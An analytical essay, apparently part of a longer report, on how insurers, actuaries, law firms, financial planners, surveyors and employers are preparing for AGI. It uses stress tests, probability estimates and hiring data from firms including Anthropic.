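Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (January 2026) argues that the coming years depend on whether AI adoption and the income from it spread smoothly or break down under financial, systemic and other pressures. According to Global Reinsurance, the institute estimates that AI investment accounted for as much as half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, with most of the effect in share prices, profits and balance sheets. An insurer with large shareholdings could therefore lose heavily if AI disappoints, which is also the danger in Ingram's fourth scenario.

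Supervisors are also concentrating on nearer-term problems. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Global Insurance Market Report 2026 mid year update* (2026) lists AI's effect on insurers' resilience to cyberattacks as a main theme for the year and AI underwriting as an additional theme.

Jeff Heaton, who works on AI at the reinsurer RGA, discussed when AGI might arrive in an article for the Society of Actuaries' *AI Bulletin January 2026* (2026), which RGA also posted on its website. He reports that estimates range from a few years to a few decades, and cites a Metaculus median of May 2033. As a warning about such dates, he recalls a 2015 prediction that truck drivers were practically no longer needed. US forecasters now expect 4% more truck-driving jobs by 2034.

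Heaton advises insurers to monitor AI's progress closely, but doesn't say what they should do if it speeds up. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI has since moved about three years earlier. An insurer that was only monitoring would have noticed the change but had no reason to act on it.

### Articles and official positions

Heaton's article doesn't show that actuaries in general expect AGI in 2033. The Society of Actuaries states that the bulletin isn't its official position. Ingram sits on the society's board, but his article has a notice that the society doesn't endorse it. Bean and Hall's survey was sponsored by two actuarial bodies, but it also has a disclaimer that its conclusions are the authors' own.

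The board that regulates British actuaries uses the *Regulatory Board Horizon Scan* from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) when deciding whether to act. In the late-2025 version, the AI item covers biased data, privacy, the reliability of outside language models, and the difficulty of explaining and checking complex models. An earlier 2025 version describes the same risks, and neither version mentions AGI. The board last held a session on the AI item in July 2023.

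AGI would fit better under another item in the scan, which covers the risk that established financial theory may fail in the face of climate change, technological advances or political upheaval. The example given is the right level of stress testing. The board held a session on this in February 2025. A member who wanted the IFoA to consider AGI could raise it under this existing item.

In May 2026 the IFoA and a banking education body published *It's still not magic*, a framework for the risks of generative AI in financial services. Of the senior practitioners and observers they surveyed, 70% agreed that using AI poses some of the greatest risks.

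US actuaries must also follow professional standards. Mitchell Stephenson, writing in the same bulletin as Heaton, lists the four usually considered most relevant to AI, and only the one on modelling has been issued or revised since 2018. He asks whether the profession needs a new standard for AI. His question is about how actuaries should use AI in their work, so a new standard might still not cover AGI as a risk to the liabilities they value.

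### Why past losses can't give a probability

AGI has no history of losses for actuaries to study, and its arrival isn't an event that repeats. By contrast, an actuary can use records of thousands of crashes to estimate how often 40-year-old drivers have one, and there are some records, though fewer, of rarer events such as severe floods. Actuaries Digital notes that limited historical data makes cyber risk hard to model, even though companies often suffer cyberattacks.

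There is an old rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If it hasn't happened in *n* years, then

chance in the next *m* years = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research got its name in 1956, so by the end of 2026 about 70 years have passed without AGI. The chance of AGI by the end of 2035 would be 9 ÷ 80, or 11%. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, is also reasonable and gives 9 ÷ 24, or 38%. The answer depends almost entirely on the starting year, and neither calculation accounts for what AI can do now.

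Bean and Hall suggest that climate change fell in their ranking partly because insurers have learned to measure and model it and now treat it as an ordinary risk. Insurers can't do the same with AGI before it arrives, so an actuary who needs a probability has to take it from conflicting forecasts and should label it as judgement.

European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to keep their chance of ruin in any year at or below 0.5%, or one in 200. The LEAP experts' figures imply that the chance of AGI averages about 1.5% a year until 2039, though it is probably lower in the next few years. If AGI's arrival had a one-in-three chance of ruining a particular insurer within the same year, that risk alone would reach the 0.5% limit. The one-in-three figure is a guess, but early AGI is likely enough to matter for capital planning.

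### A stress test for early AGI

In a stress test, an insurer or pension fund assumes that something bad has happened and calculates whether it could still pay what it owes. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the event is. To test early AGI, it would choose when a capable system arrives and how long adoption takes, say 2030 and three years. It would then estimate how these would change the numbers its financial model already uses, such as interest rates, share prices, lifespans, cancelled policies and claims.

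In this invented example, a pension fund owes 10 million a year for 25 years. It has 180 million, half in shares and half in bonds that repay in ten years. Interest rates are 4%. The surplus is the fund's assets minus the present value of the pensions it owes.

| Test | Interest rate | Shares | Years of payments | Assets | Cost of pensions | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4% | unchanged | 25 | 180 | 156 | +24 |
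| AGI brings a boom and longer lives | 6% | +20% | 30 | 182 | 138 | +45 |
| AGI brings a slump | 2% | −40% | 25 | 163 | 195 | −32 |
| AGI brings a slump and longer lives | 2% | −40% | 30 | 163 | 224 | −61 |
| AI disappoints investors | 3% | −25% | 25 | 167 | 174 | −7 |

AGI nearly doubles the pension fund's surplus in one test and wipes it out in others, so the fund can't predict the effect on its surplus from AGI's arrival date alone. In the first slump, falling share prices cost the fund 36 million. Lower interest rates cost it another 20 million because they raise the cost of the pensions by more than they raise the value of the bonds.

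The assumptions also affect one another, so a firm that tested one change at a time to save effort would miss their combined effect. Five extra years of payments cost about 10 million when interest rates are 6%, but 29 million when they are 2%. If the boom also raised wages and pensions had to grow by 3% a year to keep pace, its 45 million surplus would become a shortfall of about 10 million.

AGI's arrival date determines how long the fund has to prepare. If the fund adds 3 million a year from 2027, it will have put in 12 million by the end of 2030 and 27 million by the end of 2035. The extra money would cover most of the shortfall in the first slump if AGI arrived in 2035, but little more than a third of it if AGI arrived in 2030. Change may come step by step and then suddenly, according to a Society of Actuaries (2026) essay on retirement in 2045. The fund should therefore also test what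 happens if all the losses come in one year.

Some outcomes, like human extinction, don't belong in such a test, because extra capital can't help an insurer prepare for an event that leaves no one to make a claim. In *AI could make humans extinct say researchers*, Sellers (2026) reports that warnings of extinction are reaching insurers who are already nervous about AI.

A liability insurer needs to test whether many of its customers could claim at once. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a loss of 1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is below 1 in 500. But if all 1,000 customers rely on the same AI system, the 1% might be the chance that the system fails and they all claim together. The average cost is still 10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each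 year of owing 1 billion. Ten years without a claim wouldn't rule out this risk, since there is a 90% chance that the system would run that long without failing. As AI takes over more work, more customers are likely to depend on the same few systems. Property insurers limit how many houses they cover on one stretch of coast, and a liability insurer could limit how many of its customers depend on one AI model.

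## How do lawyers, accountants, financial planners and employers respond?

A law firm that recruits a graduate in 2026 usually hopes she will be a senior lawyer by the mid-2030s. In some forecasts, AI could do her whole job before then. The firm has no financial model like an insurer's to help it decide whether to hire her, and it can't wait for forecasters to agree because it recruits every year.

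### Law careers and AGI dates

In *When asking “What if AGI…?” is essential planning for lawyers*, Tom Martin (2025) asks what would happen to the legal profession if AGI arrived in 2030 or 2035. He wrote the column for the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells information and software to lawyers and accountants. He argues that students now starting law school would graduate into a profession "transformed beyond recognition", and that partners who plan to retire in 15 years may by then be working in a very different kind of firm.

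The table compares these careers with his two dates and with the LEAP experts' median of 2050.

| | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student who began a three-year law degree in 2025 | 2 years after graduating | 7 years after graduating | 22 years after graduating |
| Partner who plans to retire in 2040 | 10 years before retiring | 5 years before retiring | 10 years after retiring |

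The student would graduate before AGI arrives, even on the earliest date. She would face it as a junior or mid-career lawyer, after she and her employer had paid for most of her training. Martin, citing the legal author Richard Susskind, also writes that most experts now expect AGI in five to ten years, but the median forecasts from the surveys of AI researchers and the LEAP panel are more than twenty years away. The years 2030 and 2035 are still sensible dates for testing a firm's plans, because many forecasters see a substantial chance of AGI by then.

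Martin worries most about how junior lawyers will be trained. They review documents, do research and write first drafts, which earns the firm money and teaches them the job. If AI does this work more cheaply, it is unclear how anyone would become experienced enough to be a partner. He reports that some firms are redesigning junior posts around client contact, strategy and creative problem-solving, though he names none of them.

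This solution conflicts with his definition of AGI, which includes client counselling and strategic thinking. An AI that met the definition would be as good as people at the skills he tells lawyers to develop. Clients might still want a human lawyer because they trust her or need someone to hold responsible, but not because she would do the work better.

Martin's argument about fees is stronger. Suppose a contract review takes ten hours at $500 an hour, and AI reduces it to one hour. A firm that bills by the hour would then earn $500 instead of $5,000. If it charged a fixed price of $3,000, the client would pay $2,000 less than before and the firm would earn six times its hourly rate. A tool that can only review contracts would cause this problem, so a firm has reason to try fixed prices even if it doesn't believe in AGI. Martin suggests starting with small trials, which cost little if AGI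 arrives late.

### A survey with a three-year horizon

Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* surveyed 1,816 people in law, tax, audit, compliance and related fields in 62 countries in March and April 2026. It describes three paths a firm could take. On the "Elevate" path, AI does the groundwork and people concentrate on judgement. On "Scale", a firm handles more work without hiring in proportion, and on "Reimagine", it rebuilds its services around AI. A quiz that helps readers choose a path asks about their aims and worries for the next three years.

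Elevate was the most popular of the three paths, preferred by 52% of respondents. All three leave people in charge, but Elevate keeps human judgement most valuable, so the figure may reflect what professionals hope for more than what they expect. Steve Hasker, the chief executive, writes in the foreword that judgement, relationships and accountability remain human, "and that won't change". In a column for the same company, however, Martin advises lawyers to plan for the possibility that it will change.

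Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in the results. In the foreword, Hasker warns that general-purpose AI isn't good enough for high-stakes professional work and promotes the company's product, CoCounsel. According to the survey, 41% of professionals who use AI at work lack tools that meet the standard the company advertises.

In the same survey, AI meets or exceeds expectations for 66% of people whose organisation has an AI strategy, compared with 22% where there is no active strategy. The company concludes that having a strategy produces better results. But firms where AI already works well may be more likely to write a strategy, and a single survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

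The most useful result for long-range planning is that legal professionals expect AI to add 1.7 years to the time people take to develop judgement that others can trust, while tax professionals expect it to cut that time by one year. Perhaps lawyers learn more from the routine work that AI is taking over. If the lawyers are right, firms will wait longer to recover the cost of training someone, and an early AGI would leave them less time to do so.

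### Four futures for financial planners

The CFP Board, which sets the standards for Certified Financial Planners in the United States, set up a working group on AI in June 2025. Its 15 members came mostly from financial firms, such as Fidelity and Edward Jones, and from companies that sell technology to such firms. The consulting firm Heidrick & Struggles ran the exercise, which identified 35 forces that could shape the profession. Experts rated how predictable and how important each force would be over the next five to ten years.

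CFP Board's *Leading the Future* (2025) describes four possible futures, which differ in whether the public trusts financial advice from AI and whether technology companies displace traditional firms.

| Future in 2030 | Trust in AI advice | Market | What happens to planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Planner's Best Friend | High | Traditional | AI does routine work, and planners compete on coaching and complex advice |
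| MyAI | High | Disrupted | AI assistants displace many planners, and the rest specialise |
| Full-Circle Finance | Low | Traditional | An AI failure sends clients back to people, but too few planners have trained |
| Silicon Valley Joins Wall Street | Low | Disrupted | Poorer clients use cheap AI, and richer ones pay for a person |

Neither uncertainty concerns how capable AI becomes, although the group put "future capabilities of AI tools" first on its list of five major unknowns. In all four futures, AI handles the technical work while people remain better at empathy and difficult judgements. The board concludes that the human planner is "indispensable" in all of them, but the group largely built that assumption into the scenarios. To test it, the group would have needed a fifth future in which AI gives better advice than a good planner and reassures a frightened client just as well. The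 board also has an interest in this conclusion, since its certificate is valuable only while people want to become planners.

Full-Circle Finance is the most useful of the four for anyone worried that AGI will arrive late. A profession that stopped training people because it expected AGI in 2030 could face the same shortage if AGI took longer, even without an AI failure. The board recommends teaching junior planners the fundamentals even if AI does most of the routine work, partly so that they can supervise it.

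After presenting the scenarios in October 2025, the board said it would explore ways to validate AI models used in financial planning, assess whether to create a credential for AI-enabled planning, publish case studies on using AI, and make sure that its exam still tests human judgement. It set no deadlines. It also promised to monitor innovation closely, but didn't name an event that would make it change course.

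### Accountants and their older scenarios

*AI Readiness* (Kimbell, Carlebach and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit funded by the UK government agency UK Research and Innovation, set out three scenarios for law firms and mid-sized accounting firms in 2030, before ChatGPT was released. The scenarios drew on interviews and a workshop with 30 experts in summer 2019.

In "Platform Domination", a few very large companies control the data that everyone else needs, and smaller firms survive in niches. In "Bumpy Superhighway", technically skilled newcomers offer cheaper and better services, and all established firms struggle. In "Value Kaleidoscope", regulated AI lets clients search across many suppliers, which gives small firms more opportunities but reduces everyone's profits.

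These scenarios mostly depend on regulation, trade and control of data. That made sense in 2019, when a firm generally needed a large collection of its own documents to train a useful AI. A small practice can now subscribe to a general model and use it the same day. The foreword also says that mass redundancies are unlikely and that there will "always" be a need for human understanding, an assumption the CFP Board repeated four years later.

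The toolkit's exercises are less dated than its scenarios. Kimbell and colleagues tell a firm's leaders to test the firm against each future in turn, much like the stress tests that the UK government recommends to its departments. A firm could do the same exercise today with AGI in 2030 as one of the futures.

The accountancy profession's more recent guidance covers current AI tools. McArdle and Benz (2025) report in *AI Readiness Across the Professions and What it Means for Insurers* that the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) has published advice on ethical use, biased algorithms and keeping records that auditors can check. This does not show whether ICAEW or the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has also planned for AGI in the 2030s.

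### Binding rules for surveyors

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has gone furthest in regulating how its members use AI. Its *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025) took effect worldwide on 9 March 2026. McArdle and Benz, lawyers who advise insurers, call it the first binding global standard from a professional body. Firms must have policies on AI, keep a register of its risks, document the checks they make before using a tool, and tell clients when they use AI. Surveyors remain personally accountable for what the AI produces.

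The RICS standard on AI for surveyors contains both mandatory requirements and recommended practice (CMS, *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors*, 2026). It leaves out technical detail, and RICS will review it regularly as AI changes (Ward, *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*, 2026).

| Document | Period it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| RICS standard | Present use | Binding on members and regulated firms |
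| ICAEW guidance | Present use | Advice |
| Thomson Reuters survey report | About three years | Advice |
| CFP Board scenarios | To 2030 | Advice, plus the board's own commitments |
| Martin's column | To 2030 or 2035 | Advice |

Only the rules about today's tools are binding. This is partly unavoidable, because an inspector can check whether a firm has a risk register but not whether it is ready for technology nobody has built.

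Rules on how AI is used today could still affect what happens after AGI arrives. If a surveyor has to answer for every valuation and needs half an hour to check one, she can approve about 16 in an eight-hour day, even if an AI could draft thousands. Anthropic already has a similar problem, because its non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, 2026). Personal accountability could therefore keep surveyors employed for years after AI can do their work, unless RICS changes the rule or insurers accept unchecked valuations.

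### Firms are hiring fewer people

Employers have changed their hiring more than their redundancy plans. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 American companies that use Anthropic's Claude models. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. Most of the hiring reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

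Anthropic interviewed its own customers, and Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose companies for their variety, so the figures don't describe the whole economy. A few companies said AI had led them to hire more.

A hiring freeze can shrink a firm quickly. If one in ten employees leaves each year and the firm replaces nobody, it loses 27% of its staff in three years and 41% in five. A freeze also suits a firm that is unsure when AGI will arrive, because the firm can start recruiting again if AI falls short of expectations. But the people it recruits then will lack the experience they would have gained during the freeze. If a lawyer takes ten years to become a partner, a firm that recruits nobody from 2026 to 2028 will have no home-grown candidates for partner from 2036 to 2038.

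Some firms are trying to protect training. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's interviews, reports that law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that the juniors develop judgement without writing every first draft. Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could query databases themselves with AI. Neely points out that writing and defending such queries is how juniors learn what to question in the results.

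It is harder to show that AI has reduced graduate employment in general. Hale's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (2026) describes a report that concluded AI isn't the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but some evidence that firms had slowed their hiring of young people into those occupations. Both findings can be true, since a graduate who can't get a job in one occupation may find work in another.

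### Forecasts or today's tools?

Planning for AGI can be distinguished from ordinary use of AI by asking whether the firm would have made the same change if it believed that AI would never improve again.

Most of the documented changes reflect savings from tools that organisations already have, so they aren't evidence of planning for AGI. For example, one of Anthropic's customers cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it installed an agent that checks documents against its rules. The finance chief of the software company ServiceNow told investors in October 2026 that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people".

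Other employers are making forecasts, and perhaps acting on them, but only over very short periods. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99% of chief executives expected AI to reduce headcount within two years. Despite the headline, these reductions need not be layoffs, because employers could also reduce headcount by not replacing people who leave.

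Chief executives' expectations may also be too high. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two rounds of a McKinsey survey. In the earlier round, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in the next, only 14% said that it had. Different people may have answered each time, but the gap is large. Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do, while these employers overestimated how soon it would reduce their staff. This is consistent with firms adopting AI more slowly than it improves.

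What AI can do now and what employers expect it to do later often both affect the same hiring decision. A manager may leave a post empty partly because AI already does half the work and partly because she expects it to do the rest next year. A survey that measures only whether AI reduced hiring would not distinguish between these reasons.

### Firms that name a date

Dan Schulman, chief executive of the American telephone company Verizon, said on 30 September 2026 that he expected "some form of AGI" in six to 18 months, which means by the end of March 2028 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’*). He also expects a century's worth of progress within five to ten years.

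Verizon has more than 250,000 employees and contractors, and Schulman wants to replace its narrowly defined jobs with "a much more fluid organization". That would be useful if AGI arrived in 2028, but it would also help a company that only wanted to use today's AI better. A decision that makes sense only if AGI comes soon, such as refusing to sign any service contract that runs past 2028, would be a stronger sign that Verizon was planning around his date.

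Schulman seems unusual in thinking about AGI at all. Maguire (2026) writes in *AGI is coming. The future of work isn't ready* that most business leaders aren't debating whether they are ready for it, because they are busy with customers, budgets and staffing. Maguire runs an AI consultancy, so he gains if they start to worry. But he advises them to redesign work and develop people's skills whether or not AGI arrives next year.

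Banks are changing what they ask of recruits. In *Top Goldman Sachs executive says new workers will be managing 'virtual army'*, Hale (2026) reports the executive's prediction that new staff will manage AI as soon as they start. Banks would then have to teach graduates to supervise work they had never done themselves, a problem the CFP Board also identified.

### Anthropic's own workforce

AI companies have the strongest reasons to plan around an early date, and Anthropic has published the most detail about its staff. In August 2026 it surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers.

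A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the averages as 75% of working hours for Anthropic's staff and 28% for other workers. When the researchers put each group's answers into an economic model, the median staff member's answers implied US economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. Even the lower figure is more than twice the 2.5% a year that economists forecast, so the model probably predicts more growth from the same beliefs about AI than economists would.

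Anthropic's hiring has changed in line with these beliefs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company kept growing, with an emphasis on non-technical roles, and reassigned some people whose work AI had taken over. One team that used to write short texts for the website now writes prompts and tests for Claude.

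Wilmers and colleagues link the fall in junior hiring to agents the company already uses, not to a forecast. The timing fits, because openings for junior technical staff have dropped sharply since December 2025, when coding agents were improving quickly. But a manager who expects AI to do most technical work by 2030 has little reason to spend three years training a beginner, and we can't tell from hiring figures how much that expectation contributed to the fall.

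Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article, reports that outside researchers have questioned the hiring study's motives and framing. Anthropic was expected to go public soon, and a company that sells AI agents benefits if investors believe the agents can replace staff. The staff survey doesn't establish a planning date either, because it covers employees' expectations for 2030, not the company's budget. Anthropic's official forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is also several years earlier.

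### Leases, contracts and investments

Hiring is weak evidence of what a firm expects in the 2030s, because the firm can reverse its hiring decisions within months. A ten-year lease, a long outsourcing contract or an investment that takes a decade to pay off would be better evidence. The closest evidence from Anthropic's interviews is that nine of the 58 companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Outsourcing is easier to cut than permanent staff, so these cuts too could be a response to today's tools. It is unclear how many firms are adding break clauses to leases or shortening contracts because of AGI.

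GlobalCapital's *It’s time to get deadly serious about AI*, an editorial for people who work in capital markets, argues that even a small chance of AGI within ten years justifies acting now. It tells them to do more than buy shares in AI companies and chipmakers, but its only specific advice is to follow the technology's progress more closely.

An investor could go further and use the probability to value a company. Suppose a document-processing company earns 2 million a year, or 20 million over ten years, but its profits would end as soon as AGI arrived. The LEAP experts' answers imply a chance of AGI of roughly 1.5% a year, which reduces the expected total to about 18 million. Metaculus participants gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036, or about 13% a year if spread evenly, which reduces it to about 10 million. At a price of 12 million, the company is worth buying on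 the first forecast but not on the second, even before the investor allows for interest. If customers took three years to switch to AGI, the second total would rise to about 14 million, and the company would be worth buying on either forecast.
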